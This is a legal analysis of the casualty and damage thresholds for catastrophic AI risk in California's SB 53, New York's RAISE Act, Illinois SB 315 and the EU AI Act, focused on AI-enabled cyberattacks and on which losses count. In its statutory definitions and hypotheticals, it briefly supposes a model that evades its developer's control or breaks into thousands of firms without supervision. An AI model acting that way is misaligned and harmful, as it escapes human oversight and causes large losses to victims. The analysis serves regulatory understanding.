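# Casualty and damage thresholds for AI-enabled cyberattacks in California, New York and EU rules

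## What the rules are, whom they bind and what their definitions trigger

Casualty and damage thresholds are figures in a statute that mark the point at which harm from an AI system counts as catastrophic. California, New York and Illinois have enacted the same thresholds, which a single incident meets if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property losses. The three laws apply to developers of the largest general-purpose AI models. All three list a cyberattack as one way a model could cause such harm, provided the model acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The European Union regulates many of the same companies but sets no such figures. Its AI Act uses the broader term "systemic risk", and a voluntary Code of Practice describes the cyber danger in words.

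### Three state laws and one European one

California acted first, with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI legislation, reproduces the full text.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025, although she and the legislature had already agreed to rewrite it the following year. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that the rewrite would largely follow California's language. Hochul signed the rewrite on 27 March 2026, and the tracking page BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) lists it as chapter 96 of that year's laws. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison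 of the two versions, shows that the rewrite dropped the ban on a large developer deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm" and the requirement for a yearly independent audit. The rewrite also replaces "critical harm" with California's term "catastrophic risk". It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Most of it also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers have until 2028 to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires the audit.

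The EU's AI Act dates from 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Three weeks earlier, the European Commission released the Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can meet those duties. Developers have an incentive to sign because regulators presume that those who follow the Code comply with the Act, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025). A company that declines to sign, as Meta did, must still obey the Act.

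| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Training compute | over 10^26 operations | over 10^26 operations | over 10^26 operations | over 10^25 operations |
| Revenue limit for the fuller duties | over $500 million a year | over $500 million a year | over $500 million a year | none |
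| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General | European Commission's AI Office |
| Who seeks penalties | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

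The maximum state penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and less for larger ones. New York's first version allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The maximum fine under Article 101 of the EU AI Act rises with turnover.

### Who counts as a developer

In the state laws, a frontier developer is a person or company that has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A foundation model has broad training data, general-purpose output and a wide range of possible tasks. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the total, so a model can pass the threshold after its first training run. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)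 notes that a company that only licenses a model, or builds a product on top of one, is not a frontier developer. The laws place duties on the model's developer and leave attackers who use the model to criminal law.

Compute is a rough measure of cyber danger, because a smaller model may also be good at breaking into systems. The first version of New York's law covered models made by knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, but the rewrite dropped them. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be necessary.

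A frontier developer's duties depend on its revenue. One that earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates, is a large frontier developer and has more duties. In all three states, the main penalty clauses apply only to large frontier developers. A frontier developer with revenue of $400 million must still publish a basic report on each new model, notify the state of critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but those clauses provide no fine if it fails to do so.

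The RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, while SB 53 has no express territorial limit. The RAISE Act also exempts academic research at New York's accredited colleges and universities.

### Pressure from Washington

Federal law could still override these state laws. President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", and his later policy framework called for federal law to displace state law, which is known as preemption. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the California and New York acts possible prime targets. But an executive order does not repeal a state statute, and Cooley advised clients in spring 2026 that both laws remain in force until Congress or the courts act. At the Illinois signing in July, Pritzker said Congress and the president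 had "so far been unwilling" to pass similar legislation, the Daily Herald reported. The limits and penalties in the table therefore still stood as enacted at that point. SB 53 also has a clause that yields to federal preemption wherever it applies.

The states themselves could change these rules. Each year from January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. That mandate covers who falls under the law but not the definition of catastrophic risk, which contains the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. New York's regulator has broader powers. The closing sections of the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* let the new office make rules, including further reporting requirements, and its yearly report from 2028 must include any changes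 to the act that it recommends.

### The state definition, element by element

The signed New York text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines catastrophic risk as SB 53 does, including the clause on models that evade control. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats the same wording. In each, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" of an event with five elements:

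1. The harm figure. More than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or the property loss exceeds $1 billion. Either is enough. Exactly 50 casualties, or exactly $1 billion, is not.
2. The kind of loss. Apart from death and serious injury, only damage to or loss of property counts. Property may be tangible or intangible, but a fall in the value of equity, such as a victim's share price, does not count.
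3. The single incident. The casualties or the losses must arise from one incident. Many smaller attacks do not add up to a catastrophe, however large their total.
4. The model's conduct. The model must do one of three things: give expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it, without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.
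5. The causal link. The developer's development, storage, use or deployment of the model must "materially contribute" to the harm. The word "storage" brings in a developer that never released the model, for instance one from which thieves copied it.

A risk has to satisfy all five conditions. For a cyberattack, the fourth is the most distinctive because it depends on how closely people supervised the model, which is unrelated to the size of the damage. The same oversight condition applies to extortion and theft, so it would still apply if a prosecutor called a ransomware attack by either of those names. An attack by a model that has evaded its user's control could instead qualify under the evasion clause, which does not mention oversight.

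None of the three acts defines the key terms "cyberattack", "serious injury", "incident", "foreseeable" or "meaningful". Small changes in wording can therefore change the meaning, and law-firm summaries make some. Morrison Foerster's summary of the Illinois definition refers to a model that will "cause" more than $1 billion in damage, which would set a stricter causal test for property than for casualties. The act uses material contribution as the test for both. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) includes fraud in the list of crimes. The act does not list fraud, but it does list theft, "including theft by false pretense".

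Illinois does define "deploy" more narrowly than the other two states. In all three, a developer does not deploy a model by giving it to outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it. Illinois also excludes giving it to them mainly for research, so more outsiders can receive a model before the duties that attach to deployment begin.

Three exclusions narrow the definition. The first removes risk from information that a model outputs if people could find substantially similar information from a source other than a foundation model. This fits a model that explains an attack better than one that carries it out. The second removes lawful activity of the federal government, which would cover a lawful federal hacking operation but not one by a foreign state. The third removes harm from a model in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute. This largely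 restates the causal link, but it matters for cyberattacks because an AI agent typically works through scanners, scripts and other tools that people wrote without it.

### Defining a danger by its harm or by a capability

California and New York define catastrophic risk by the deaths, injuries and dollar losses that might result from a model, rather than by what the model can do. Those outcomes also depend on who uses the model, which systems it can reach, how well the owners defend those systems and how fast they recover. A capability-based definition would be based on performance, such as whether the model can find and exploit an unknown flaw in a well-defended network without human help. A developer can test for that ability before release, but it can only forecast a billion dollars of damage or count it afterwards.

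The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same model. A mediocre model that spreads crude malware through software used by thousands of hospitals could meet the casualty threshold while failing every advanced hacking test. A much more skilled model kept in a well-guarded laboratory might get the highest scores on those tests and still pose little foreseeable risk of harm on that scale. The state definition's only measure of skill, "expert-level assistance", applies to weapons of mass destruction and not to cyberattacks. An unsupervised cyberattack counts however simple it is, provided that the harm is large enough.

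The EU definition of systemic risk combines capability and harm, without a number for either. Under Article 3(65) of the AI Act, the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The effects must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the line of businesses that build on a model and pass it on. Article 3(64) ties "high-impact" to the most advanced models of the day, so the standard rises as the technology improves. Article 51 gives regulators a firmer test by presuming that a model has such capabilities if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. According to CSET, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3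 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all exceeded that threshold in July 2025.

The Code of Practice puts more weight on capability. Signatories must always assess four risks, including cyber offence, and compare their estimate of each with risk tiers they set beforehand. The tiers must be measurable and based on what models can do. Each company still chooses how much risk to accept, as CSET notes, but it must choose before it knows how a particular model will score.

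The state laws also address capability, by requiring large frontier developers to publish a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe, among other things, the thresholds the developer uses to judge whether a model has "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The legislatures defined the harm but let the companies set the capability thresholds. None of the three acts supplies a method for determining which capabilities could lead to the harm it defines.

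### What follows from a catastrophic risk

None of the state acts forbids a developer to release a model that poses a catastrophic risk, and New York deleted the clause that would have come closest. The European scheme is stricter for signatories of the Code, who are supposed to release a model only once every systemic risk is at an acceptable level. New York and Illinois do bar large frontier developers from operating a model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but that statement covers ownership, addresses and contact persons, not the model's risks.

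The definition of catastrophic risk determines what several duties cover. A large developer's framework must explain how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, how it uses outside evaluators and how it handles risk from models it runs only internally. With each new or substantially modified frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state a summary of its internal-use assessments every three months, unless another schedule applies. A frontier developer must report harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized as a critical safety incident. A materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk is unlawful unless the developer made it in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

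The framework has more force than a transparency document usually does, because a large developer must comply with it. If a developer writes that it will not release a model above some level of hacking skill without certain safeguards, and then releases one without them, the Attorney General can seek a penalty. The developer can still change its own threshold by revising the framework, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

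In California and Illinois, the definition also affects what some employees may disclose. A frontier developer may not retaliate against employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents for telling the authorities, or certain colleagues, that a catastrophic risk poses a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. Because that wording fits casualties better than financial losses, an employee who foresees a billion-dollar attack that would endanger nobody would probably have to rely on the other protected ground, a violation of the act, or on general whistleblower law. California's version is wider in one respect, because its whistleblower chapter refers to foundation models rather than frontier models and so also covers a frontier developer's smaller systems. New York removed the section on employees when it rewrote its law.

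The three acts give victims of an attack no new claim. The New York and Illinois acts state that they create no private right of action, so a private person cannot sue over a violation. California's SB 53 has no such sentence, but only the Attorney General can seek its civil penalty, and the only private suits it provides for are by employees over retaliation. A hospital or bank that lost $1 billion would have to sue under ordinary law, for instance for negligence, and the three acts leave existing rights and remedies unchanged. In New York, a large developer would likely respond that another person, entity or factor was responsible for the harm, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* preserves its right to argue this.

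## The figures: more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in a single incident

Lawmakers in California and New York arrived at the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion over two years of drafting. They changed the number of casualties, the dollar amount and the rule for adding up related attacks, and gave almost no reasons for the changes.

### How the numbers changed

California's first attempt was SB 1047, a stricter bill by Senator Scott Wiener that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. In an early version, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, the cyberattack threshold was "at least $500 million of damage" to critical infrastructure, with no casualty figure. By June 2024 Wiener had agreed to a clause covering mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, "either in a single incident or over multiple related incidents", according to *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024),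 a staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The bill's definitions did not include a number for "mass casualties". The legislature passed the bill that August with both the casualty and damage tests, and it still covered a series of attacks as well as a single one, as the security trade body ASIS reported in *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*.

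Wiener's second bill, SB 53, used exact numbers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the staff analysis for a hearing on 16 July 2025, describes a test of more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The committee's amendments, in the same document, lowered the 100 to 50. By September the words "scheme, or course of conduct" had also been removed. New York's legislature had passed the first RAISE Act in June 2025 with a test of 100 or more people or at least $1 billion, which did not have to result from a single incident. The 2026 rewrite replaced that test with California's.

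| Version | People | Damage | How attacks add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, early text | no figure for cyberattacks | at least $500 million | no rule |
| SB 1047, June 2024 | "mass casualties" | at least $500 million, indexed to inflation | one incident or several related ones |
| RAISE Act, first version, June 2025 | 100 or more | at least $1 billion | no rule |
| SB 53, 8 July 2025 | more than 100 | more than $1 billion | one incident, scheme or course of conduct |
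| SB 53, committee amendments, July 2025 | more than 50 | more than $1 billion | one incident, scheme or course of conduct |
| SB 53 as enacted; RAISE Act as amended; Illinois SB 315 | more than 50 | more than $1 billion | one incident |

Committee staff explained the figures in only one sentence of the July analysis, writing that the high threshold means that "only the most dire situations are captured". That explains why the figures are high, but 100 people or $2 billion would have served the same purpose. Staff explained at some length why the committee wanted a revenue threshold, outside audits and faster reporting of imminent dangers, but they did not explain the cut from 100 people to 50, which appears only in the marked-up text of the bill.

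Staff also linked the definition to advice from the expert group that Newsom convened after his veto. The group had recommended focusing on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from older technology such as search engines. This advice helps in choosing which kinds of model conduct to list, but it gives no basis for preferring $1 billion to the previous year's $500 million.

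A second staff analysis, the committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (September 2025), describes how lawmakers narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns" by dropping the audits, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and narrowing "various definitions". Staff did not mention that lawmakers had also removed the phrase "scheme, or course of conduct", although its removal may exclude more cyberattacks from the law than either the 50-person or the $1 billion threshold does.

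### Reading the test

The casualty and damage thresholds are alternatives and cannot be combined, so an attack that seriously injures 45 people and destroys $900 million of property meets neither. Deaths and serious injuries do seem to count together, because the acts refer to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people". On that reading, 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries make 51, the lowest number that qualifies. New York's first version would have counted an incident that exactly met either of its figures. For damage, this difference has no practical effect, since nobody can estimate losses on this scale to the dollar.

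The single-incident requirement probably applies to casualties as well as property loss. A lawyer could argue that it limits only property loss, and that casualties may be added up over several incidents, because the words "arising from a single incident" come directly after the property clause. That argument is weak because the list of model conduct is part of the same phrase, so it would also stop applying to casualties. In the September analysis, committee staff also named both kinds of harm and then wrote that "such harm must arise from a single incident".

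The missing definition of "serious injury" is a bigger gap. AGORA's copy of SB 53 also uses "bodily injury" in its definition of a critical safety incident and "serious physical injury" in its rule on 24-hour reports, and defines none of the three terms. A court might borrow a definition from another statute, but those definitions differ. New York's no-fault car insurance law defines "serious injury" to include any fracture. The state's Penal Law defines "serious physical injury" more strictly, as an injury that creates a substantial risk of death or causes lasting harm. California's Penal Code counts a concussion or a broken bone as "serious bodily injury".

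If an attack on railway signals caused a crash that killed two people and broke the bones of 60 others, the count would be 62 under the insurance definition but might be a dozen under New York's criminal definition, depending on how well the fractures healed.

These definitions fit crashes and assaults better than delayed medical care, the most likely physical harm from a cyberattack. A patient whose cancer operation is delayed by two months may lose years of life without an injury that a doctor would record. A large attack on hospitals might meet the test only if such patients count.

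### One incident or 2,000

Suppose a model finds a flaw in widely used accounting software and, without supervision, uses it to break into 2,000 firms, each of which loses property worth $600,000. If the whole attack counts as one incident, the total loss of $1.2 billion exceeds the $1 billion threshold. If each break-in counts as a separate incident, the largest loss is 0.06% of the threshold, and the attack is far from catastrophic under the law.

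Insurers and their customers have argued for decades over what counts as a single incident, because many policies set their limits and deductibles per "occurrence". After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center claimed that the two aircraft strikes were two occurrences, each insured for about $3.5 billion. Juries decided differently for different insurers, depending on the policy wording that bound each insurer.

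Courts in California and New York also use different tests to decide whether losses count as one occurrence under an insurance policy. California courts generally look for the underlying cause. In *EOTT Energy v. Storebrand* (1996), a company had lost diesel fuel in hundreds of separate thefts, and its insurers wanted to apply the deductible to each one. The Court of Appeal held that the thefts could be a single occurrence if they were part of one organized scheme. Unless the policy settles the matter, New York courts ask whether the events were close in time and place and part of one unbroken chain of causes. In *Appalachian Insurance v. General Electric* (2007), the state's highest court applied that test and held that each person's exposure to asbestos was a separate occurrence, even though all the claims concerned one manufacturer's turbines.

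Under the Californian approach, the 2,000 break-ins look like one incident because one attacker exploited one flaw. The New York approach gives less support for treating them as one, because the firms are in different places, the model may reach them weeks apart, and each firm's failure to install a patch could count as an intervening cause. The same wording in SB 53 and the RAISE Act could therefore lead to different results in the two states. Insurance cases, which depend on what the parties to a contract agreed, would not bind either court, but a judge with no statutory definition would probably look at them.

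The text gives some support to the broader reading. It refers to a single incident "involving a frontier model doing any of the following", which ties the incident to what the model does rather than to who suffers. Under that wording, a self-spreading program that a model releases once can easily be treated as one incident. The 2017 NotPetya malware spread in much this way from one Ukrainian software supplier and cost companies around the world about $10 billion, by a White House estimate. The case is harder if an attacker starts the model afresh against each firm, because that makes 2,000 separate runs. SB 53 also requires courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes.

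The drafting history supports the opposite reading, and probably matters more for a long campaign. SB 1047 covered "multiple related incidents", and SB 53 covered a "scheme, or course of conduct" until lawmakers removed that phrase in the summer of 2025. Courts usually assume that a legislature that deletes words meant to change the law, so it would be odd to read "single incident" as covering a months-long scheme.

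Campaigns also tend to change over time. If defenders close one flaw after $600 million of losses and the attacker then uses a second flaw to cause $600 million more, the losses might count as two incidents even under a cause-based test, each below the threshold. Reinsurers, who insure insurers, commonly include an "hours clause" in their contracts for natural catastrophes. The clause groups all losses from one event within a set period, such as 72 hours for a windstorm. None of the three acts has a similar provision. A campaign that causes $100 million of damage a week for 12 weeks would exceed $1 billion under a three-month window but not under a 72-hour window.

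Developers have to assess catastrophic risk in advance, so they will decide before any court does whether a single incident means the attack on one victim or the whole campaign. A developer that counts by victim will find far fewer catastrophic risks than one that counts by campaign. The acts do not require developers to say which method they use, and unless they say so, two companies' assessments may not be comparable.

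### Deaths from cyberattacks

No cyberattack is known to have directly killed more than 50 people. The evidence on deaths comes mainly from hospitals affected by ransomware, which is malware that locks a victim's systems until the victim pays.

*Hacked to Death?* (2023), by Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay of the University of Minnesota, contains the most careful estimate. They estimated that from 2016 to 2021 ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed between 42 and 67 patients covered by Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people. They built a database of the attacks, linked it to Medicare claims records, and compared attacked hospitals with hospitals that were not attacked. Patient numbers fell by roughly a fifth in the first week of an attack, so the people who still came in may have been sicker or healthier than usual.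 To avoid that distortion, the researchers looked at patients who were already in the hospital when the attack began. Around 3 in 100 hospitalized Medicare patients normally die in the hospital, and during an attack the figure rose to about 4 in 100.

That range includes the legal figure, but it is the total for six years of attacks by different criminals on different hospitals. No single attack in it comes close to 51 deaths. The estimate excludes patients with other insurance, patients whose ambulances had to drive further, and patients whose treatment came late, but the gap is still large. If an attack causes one extra death for every 100 patients in the hospital, it would have to affect 5,100 patients to cause 51 deaths. No American hospital has that many beds, so the attack would need to disable many hospitals at once, most plausibly through a supplier they share.

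On 3 June 2024, the criminal group Qilin attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for several large London hospitals. Hospitals postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 planned procedures. A year later, King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust confirmed that one patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. Its investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack. The *Health Service Journal* reported that the attack had affected the care of about 170 patients, most of whom suffered what the health service classes as low harm. Counting all of these patients would put the attack well over the 50-person threshold, but counting only deaths and severe harm would leave it far below. Whether the attack qualifies therefore depends more on the definition of "serious injury" than on whether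 the threshold is 50 or 100 people.

Linking a death to a cyberattack is difficult even when the timing looks clear. In September 2020, ransomware forced the University Hospital in Düsseldorf to turn away an ambulance carrying a 78-year-old woman, who died after a longer drive to Wuppertal. German prosecutors opened a negligent homicide investigation but closed it because they concluded she would probably have died anyway.

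Deaths that appear only in statistics should count toward the 50-person test in a forecast. The definition concerns a "foreseeable and material risk", and a developer can foresee that an attack on hospital software would kill more than 50 people without knowing who they would be. Public health agencies routinely make such forecasts. A developer that ignored statistical deaths would leave out most of the deaths that cyberattacks are known to cause.

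Deaths caused by an attack are hard to prove afterwards. In the Minnesota figures, of every 4 patients who died during an attack, about 3 would have died without it. The chance that the attack caused any particular death is then about 25%, which is below the civil standard of more likely than not. American courts have faced this problem in cases about drugs and chemicals. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a federal appeals court applying California law held that plaintiffs who rely on statistics must show that the drug more than doubled the risk, whereas ransomware raised patients' risk of death by about a third.

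An injured person who sues has to show who harmed them, whereas California, in enforcing SB 53, would only need to show how many people the attack killed. An estimate of 80 excess deaths with a narrow margin of error would be good evidence that more than 50 people died, even if nobody could identify any of them. No court has ruled on whether that is enough. The phrase "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" seems to mean identifiable people, and a developer's lawyers would certainly argue that it does.

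### Are the figures too high?

The thresholds attracted little argument in Sacramento. The September analysis quotes two long letters. Anthropic, writing in support, referred to "a mass casualty incident or substantial monetary damages" but did not discuss the numbers. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups wanted amendments because they objected to the focus on developer size, a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error, and vague terms in the whistleblower section. They did not ask for different harm figures.

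There is still a good case that the figures are too high. Ransomware attacks have probably been killing hospital patients for years, and an AI system that doubled their number could cause dozens of extra deaths without any single incident reaching 51. SB 1047 would have banned the release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a high threshold protected developers from a drastic result. SB 53 has milder consequences for developers, mainly requiring assessment and disclosure, yet its dollar threshold is twice as high. In the July analysis, committee staff argued for audits on the grounds that accountability "should not hinge on a catastrophic safety incident", a principle that fits awkwardly with a definition that starts at 51 casualties.

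Supporters of a narrow law can reply that the figures define a risk to look for in advance, before anyone has died. Single ransomware attacks regularly cost a large company tens of millions of dollars, so a threshold of $10 million would bring ordinary crime into every assessment and draw attention away from the rare disasters that lawmakers had in mind. Smaller harms remain subject to criminal law and ordinary lawsuits. A number also gives developers a clearer standard than an adjective would. The trade groups had asked for a "brightline threshold" in the whistleblower rules for much the same reason.

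Putting a dollar value on deaths allows a rough comparison of the two figures. In 2024 the US Department of Transportation valued a prevented death at $13.7 million when weighing the costs and benefits of safety rules. At that rate, 51 deaths equal about $700 million, and the 101 deaths in the July draft about $1.4 billion. By this measure, the cut to 50 made the casualty test easier to meet than the damage test, and it is easier still because serious injuries count as much as deaths. The committee's analyses did not include this comparison. It suggests that 50 is not too high relative to $1 billion, and that critics who want the law to cover more cyberattacks would gain more from restoring the words "scheme, or course of conduct" than from lowering either number.

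### A yearly review that leaves the figures alone

California's yearly review will not revisit the harm figures, because it covers only who falls under the law. According to AGORA's text, the criteria that the Department of Technology must apply include whether a company can tell early on that the law covers it, how simple that is to determine and whether outsiders can verify the answer. In a passage about which developers a law should cover, the expert group had urged lawmakers to create ways to update "specific quantitative values" and even to change the measures altogether. The legislature applied that advice to computing power and revenue but not to the harm figures. The July draft had the same limit, although it would have let the Attorney General change the definition of a large developer by regulation.

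Inflation will reduce the real value of SB 53's $1 billion threshold because the law does not adjust it for rising prices. SB 1047 would have raised its $500 million threshold every year in line with California's consumer prices. After ten years of 3% inflation, $1 billion would buy what about $744 million buys today, so the property test will slowly become easier to meet while the casualty test stays the same. The legislature would have to pass a new act to change either figure.

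## Whether business interruption and data loss count as property damage

The $1 billion threshold covers only property losses, so it may exclude much of what a cyberattack costs. After a serious attack, companies often lose more money from idle factories and missed sales than from ruined equipment. The California, New York and Illinois rules do not specify whether that lost income counts, and several of the costliest attacks on record would meet the threshold only if it does.

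### What the text counts

The California and New York acts both count "damage to, or loss of, property". AGORA's copy of SB 53 and the New York State Senate's text of the New York act define property as "tangible or intangible property". Tangible property is physical, such as a server or a turbine, while intangible property is a right or interest without physical form, such as a patent, a bank balance or a share in a company. Neither act defines "damage" or "loss", or mentions data, lost revenue or the cost of restoring systems.

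Without the exclusion for lost equity value, a small fall in a large company's share price could meet the $1 billion threshold. A company worth $50 billion loses that much market value if its shares fall by 2%, which can happen on an ordinary trading day.

A lawyer arguing that lost income counts would start with this exclusion. Courts often assume that a legislature that writes one exception did not intend others. On that argument, lawmakers excluded one kind of financial loss and left the rest in, including income lost while systems are down. A September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gives the argument some support, because it lists the equity exclusion among the changes lawmakers made to satisfy the bill's opponents. Lawmakers made no similar change for lost income.

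The reply is that an exception only removes things that the rule would otherwise cover. California's highest court held in *Payne v. Elliot* (1880) that shares are property, so a fall in their value could count as property damage unless the act excluded it. Lost income needs no exclusion if it was never property.

Under California law, something is property if it can be precisely defined and exclusively controlled, and if its owner has a legitimate claim to that exclusivity. Judge Kozinski explained this test in *Kremen v. Network Solutions, Inc.* (2003), a federal appeals decision about a stolen domain name. A carmaker's sales for next month don't meet it, because nobody can define them precisely in advance and customers are free to buy from someone else. The reply therefore seems stronger than the argument from the equity exclusion.

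Some things close to income do pass the test. An unpaid invoice is a right to a definite sum, and its owner can sell it. California's Business and Professions Code also treats the goodwill of a business as property, and defines it as the expectation of continued public patronage. A company that permanently loses customers after an attack could claim hundreds of millions of dollars in lost goodwill. But goodwill is part of what a company's shares are worth, so a developer would answer that the equity exclusion rules out this loss.

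The drafting history is of limited help in deciding whether lost income counts as property damage. New York's first version counted "damages to rights in money or property", and the 2025 drafts of SB 53 had nearly the same phrase. The final texts dropped the reference to money, but this may not have narrowed the law, because the new definition includes intangible property, which already covers bank balances and debts. Income that a company expected to earn was probably not a "right in money" under the old wording either.

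A better argument for counting lost income is based on how courts value damage. If a driver wrecks a taxi, the owner can often recover the fares lost during repairs as well as the repair bill. A court could value damage to a factory's control system in the same way and include the profits lost while the factory was shut down, which would count lost income without treating it as property. However, lawyers distinguish "damage", the harm itself, from "damages", the money a court awards for it. The enacted texts use "damage", and they measure the amount of damage to property rather than everything a victim could recover in a lawsuit.

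### Deleted, copied and locked data

Data is easier to classify than income. The *Kremen* case concerned the domain name sex.com, which Gary Kremen registered in 1994. Stephen Cohen sent the registrar, Network Solutions, a forged letter, and the company transferred the name to him without contacting Kremen. Kremen won a $65 million judgment against Cohen, but Cohen moved his money abroad, so Kremen also sued Network Solutions for conversion, the civil wrong of taking or disposing of someone else's property.

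Network Solutions argued that conversion protects only tangible things, but Kozinski held that the domain name was intangible property that could be converted. He thought it would be odd if burning a company's file room were conversion but hacking into its computer and deleting the data were not. He also relied on a 1941 California case about destroyed index cards, in which the owner recovered the value of the customer information as well as the value of the cards. By analogy, the loss from an attack that wipes a customer database includes the value of the data as well as any damage to the disk.

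The federal judges asked the California Supreme Court to settle the point, but it declined, so *Kremen* is only a federal court's reading of state law. California state courts may give it weight but do not have to follow it.

New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, reached a similar result four years later in *Thyroff v. Nationwide Mut. Ins. Co* (2007). Louis Thyroff, an insurance agent, kept customer records on a computer he leased from Nationwide, and the company took the machine back with his data on it. The court allowed him to sue for conversion of the electronic records. It limited the ruling to records that were "indistinguishable from printed documents", as Legal Newsline's *New York High Court answers conversion question* reported. A client spreadsheet fits that description better than the settings of an industrial control system do.

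Internet Library, a digest of internet cases, describes a federal court that applied Massachusetts law and declined to follow *Thyroff*, reasoning that most courts did not recognize conversion of this kind of data. This disagreement matters less for SB 53 and the RAISE Act than for ordinary lawsuits, because the acts' own definitions include intangible property. A court still has to decide whether an attack damaged the data or caused its loss.

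Deleting data clearly counts as property damage, but copying it often does not. In a 2022 California appeal (Justia, 2022), two people sued insurers and investigators who had allegedly copied their electronic litigation files from another company's system. The court held that they had not alleged an injury to their property. As the law firm Severson & Werson noted in its summary, the copying did not corrupt the files, and the owners could use them as before. A thief who copies the medical records of 100 million people causes a great deal of harm, but perhaps little or no property loss under this reasoning.

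Trade secrets are different because their value depends on secrecy. The US Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a trade secret can be property, and that its owner loses that property when others learn the secret. If an AI agent copied a chip designer's unpublished plans and posted them online, the designer would still have every file but would have lost the exclusive right that made them valuable. The loss would be hard to price, because the designer might reasonably cite its research costs and the AI's developer might reasonably cite the plans' much lower resale value.

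Ransomware usually leaves the data in place but locks the owner out. The leading California decision on impaired computers is the state Supreme Court's *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Kourosh Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six mass e-mails criticizing the company to as many as 35,000 employee addresses. Intel sued for trespass to chattels, which covers interference with personal property that is too minor to count as conversion. Intel lost because the messages neither damaged its computers nor slowed them down. The court held that the time employees spent reading and discussing the e-mails was not an injury to the computers.

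The same opinion helps the victim of a ransomware attack. The judges approved an earlier case in which automated calls overloaded a telephone company's system and shut out some of its customers. They also repeated the rule that an owner may recover for "the impairment of the property or the loss of its use". Locked servers meet that description, even if the owner later recovers every file. But the injury is to the servers, and not every loss that follows is property damage under the decision, since the court refused to count the working hours Intel lost.

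### Insurance cases and the word "physical"

Insurers disputed similar wording before any AI law existed, because property policies usually cover direct physical loss of, or damage to, the insured property.

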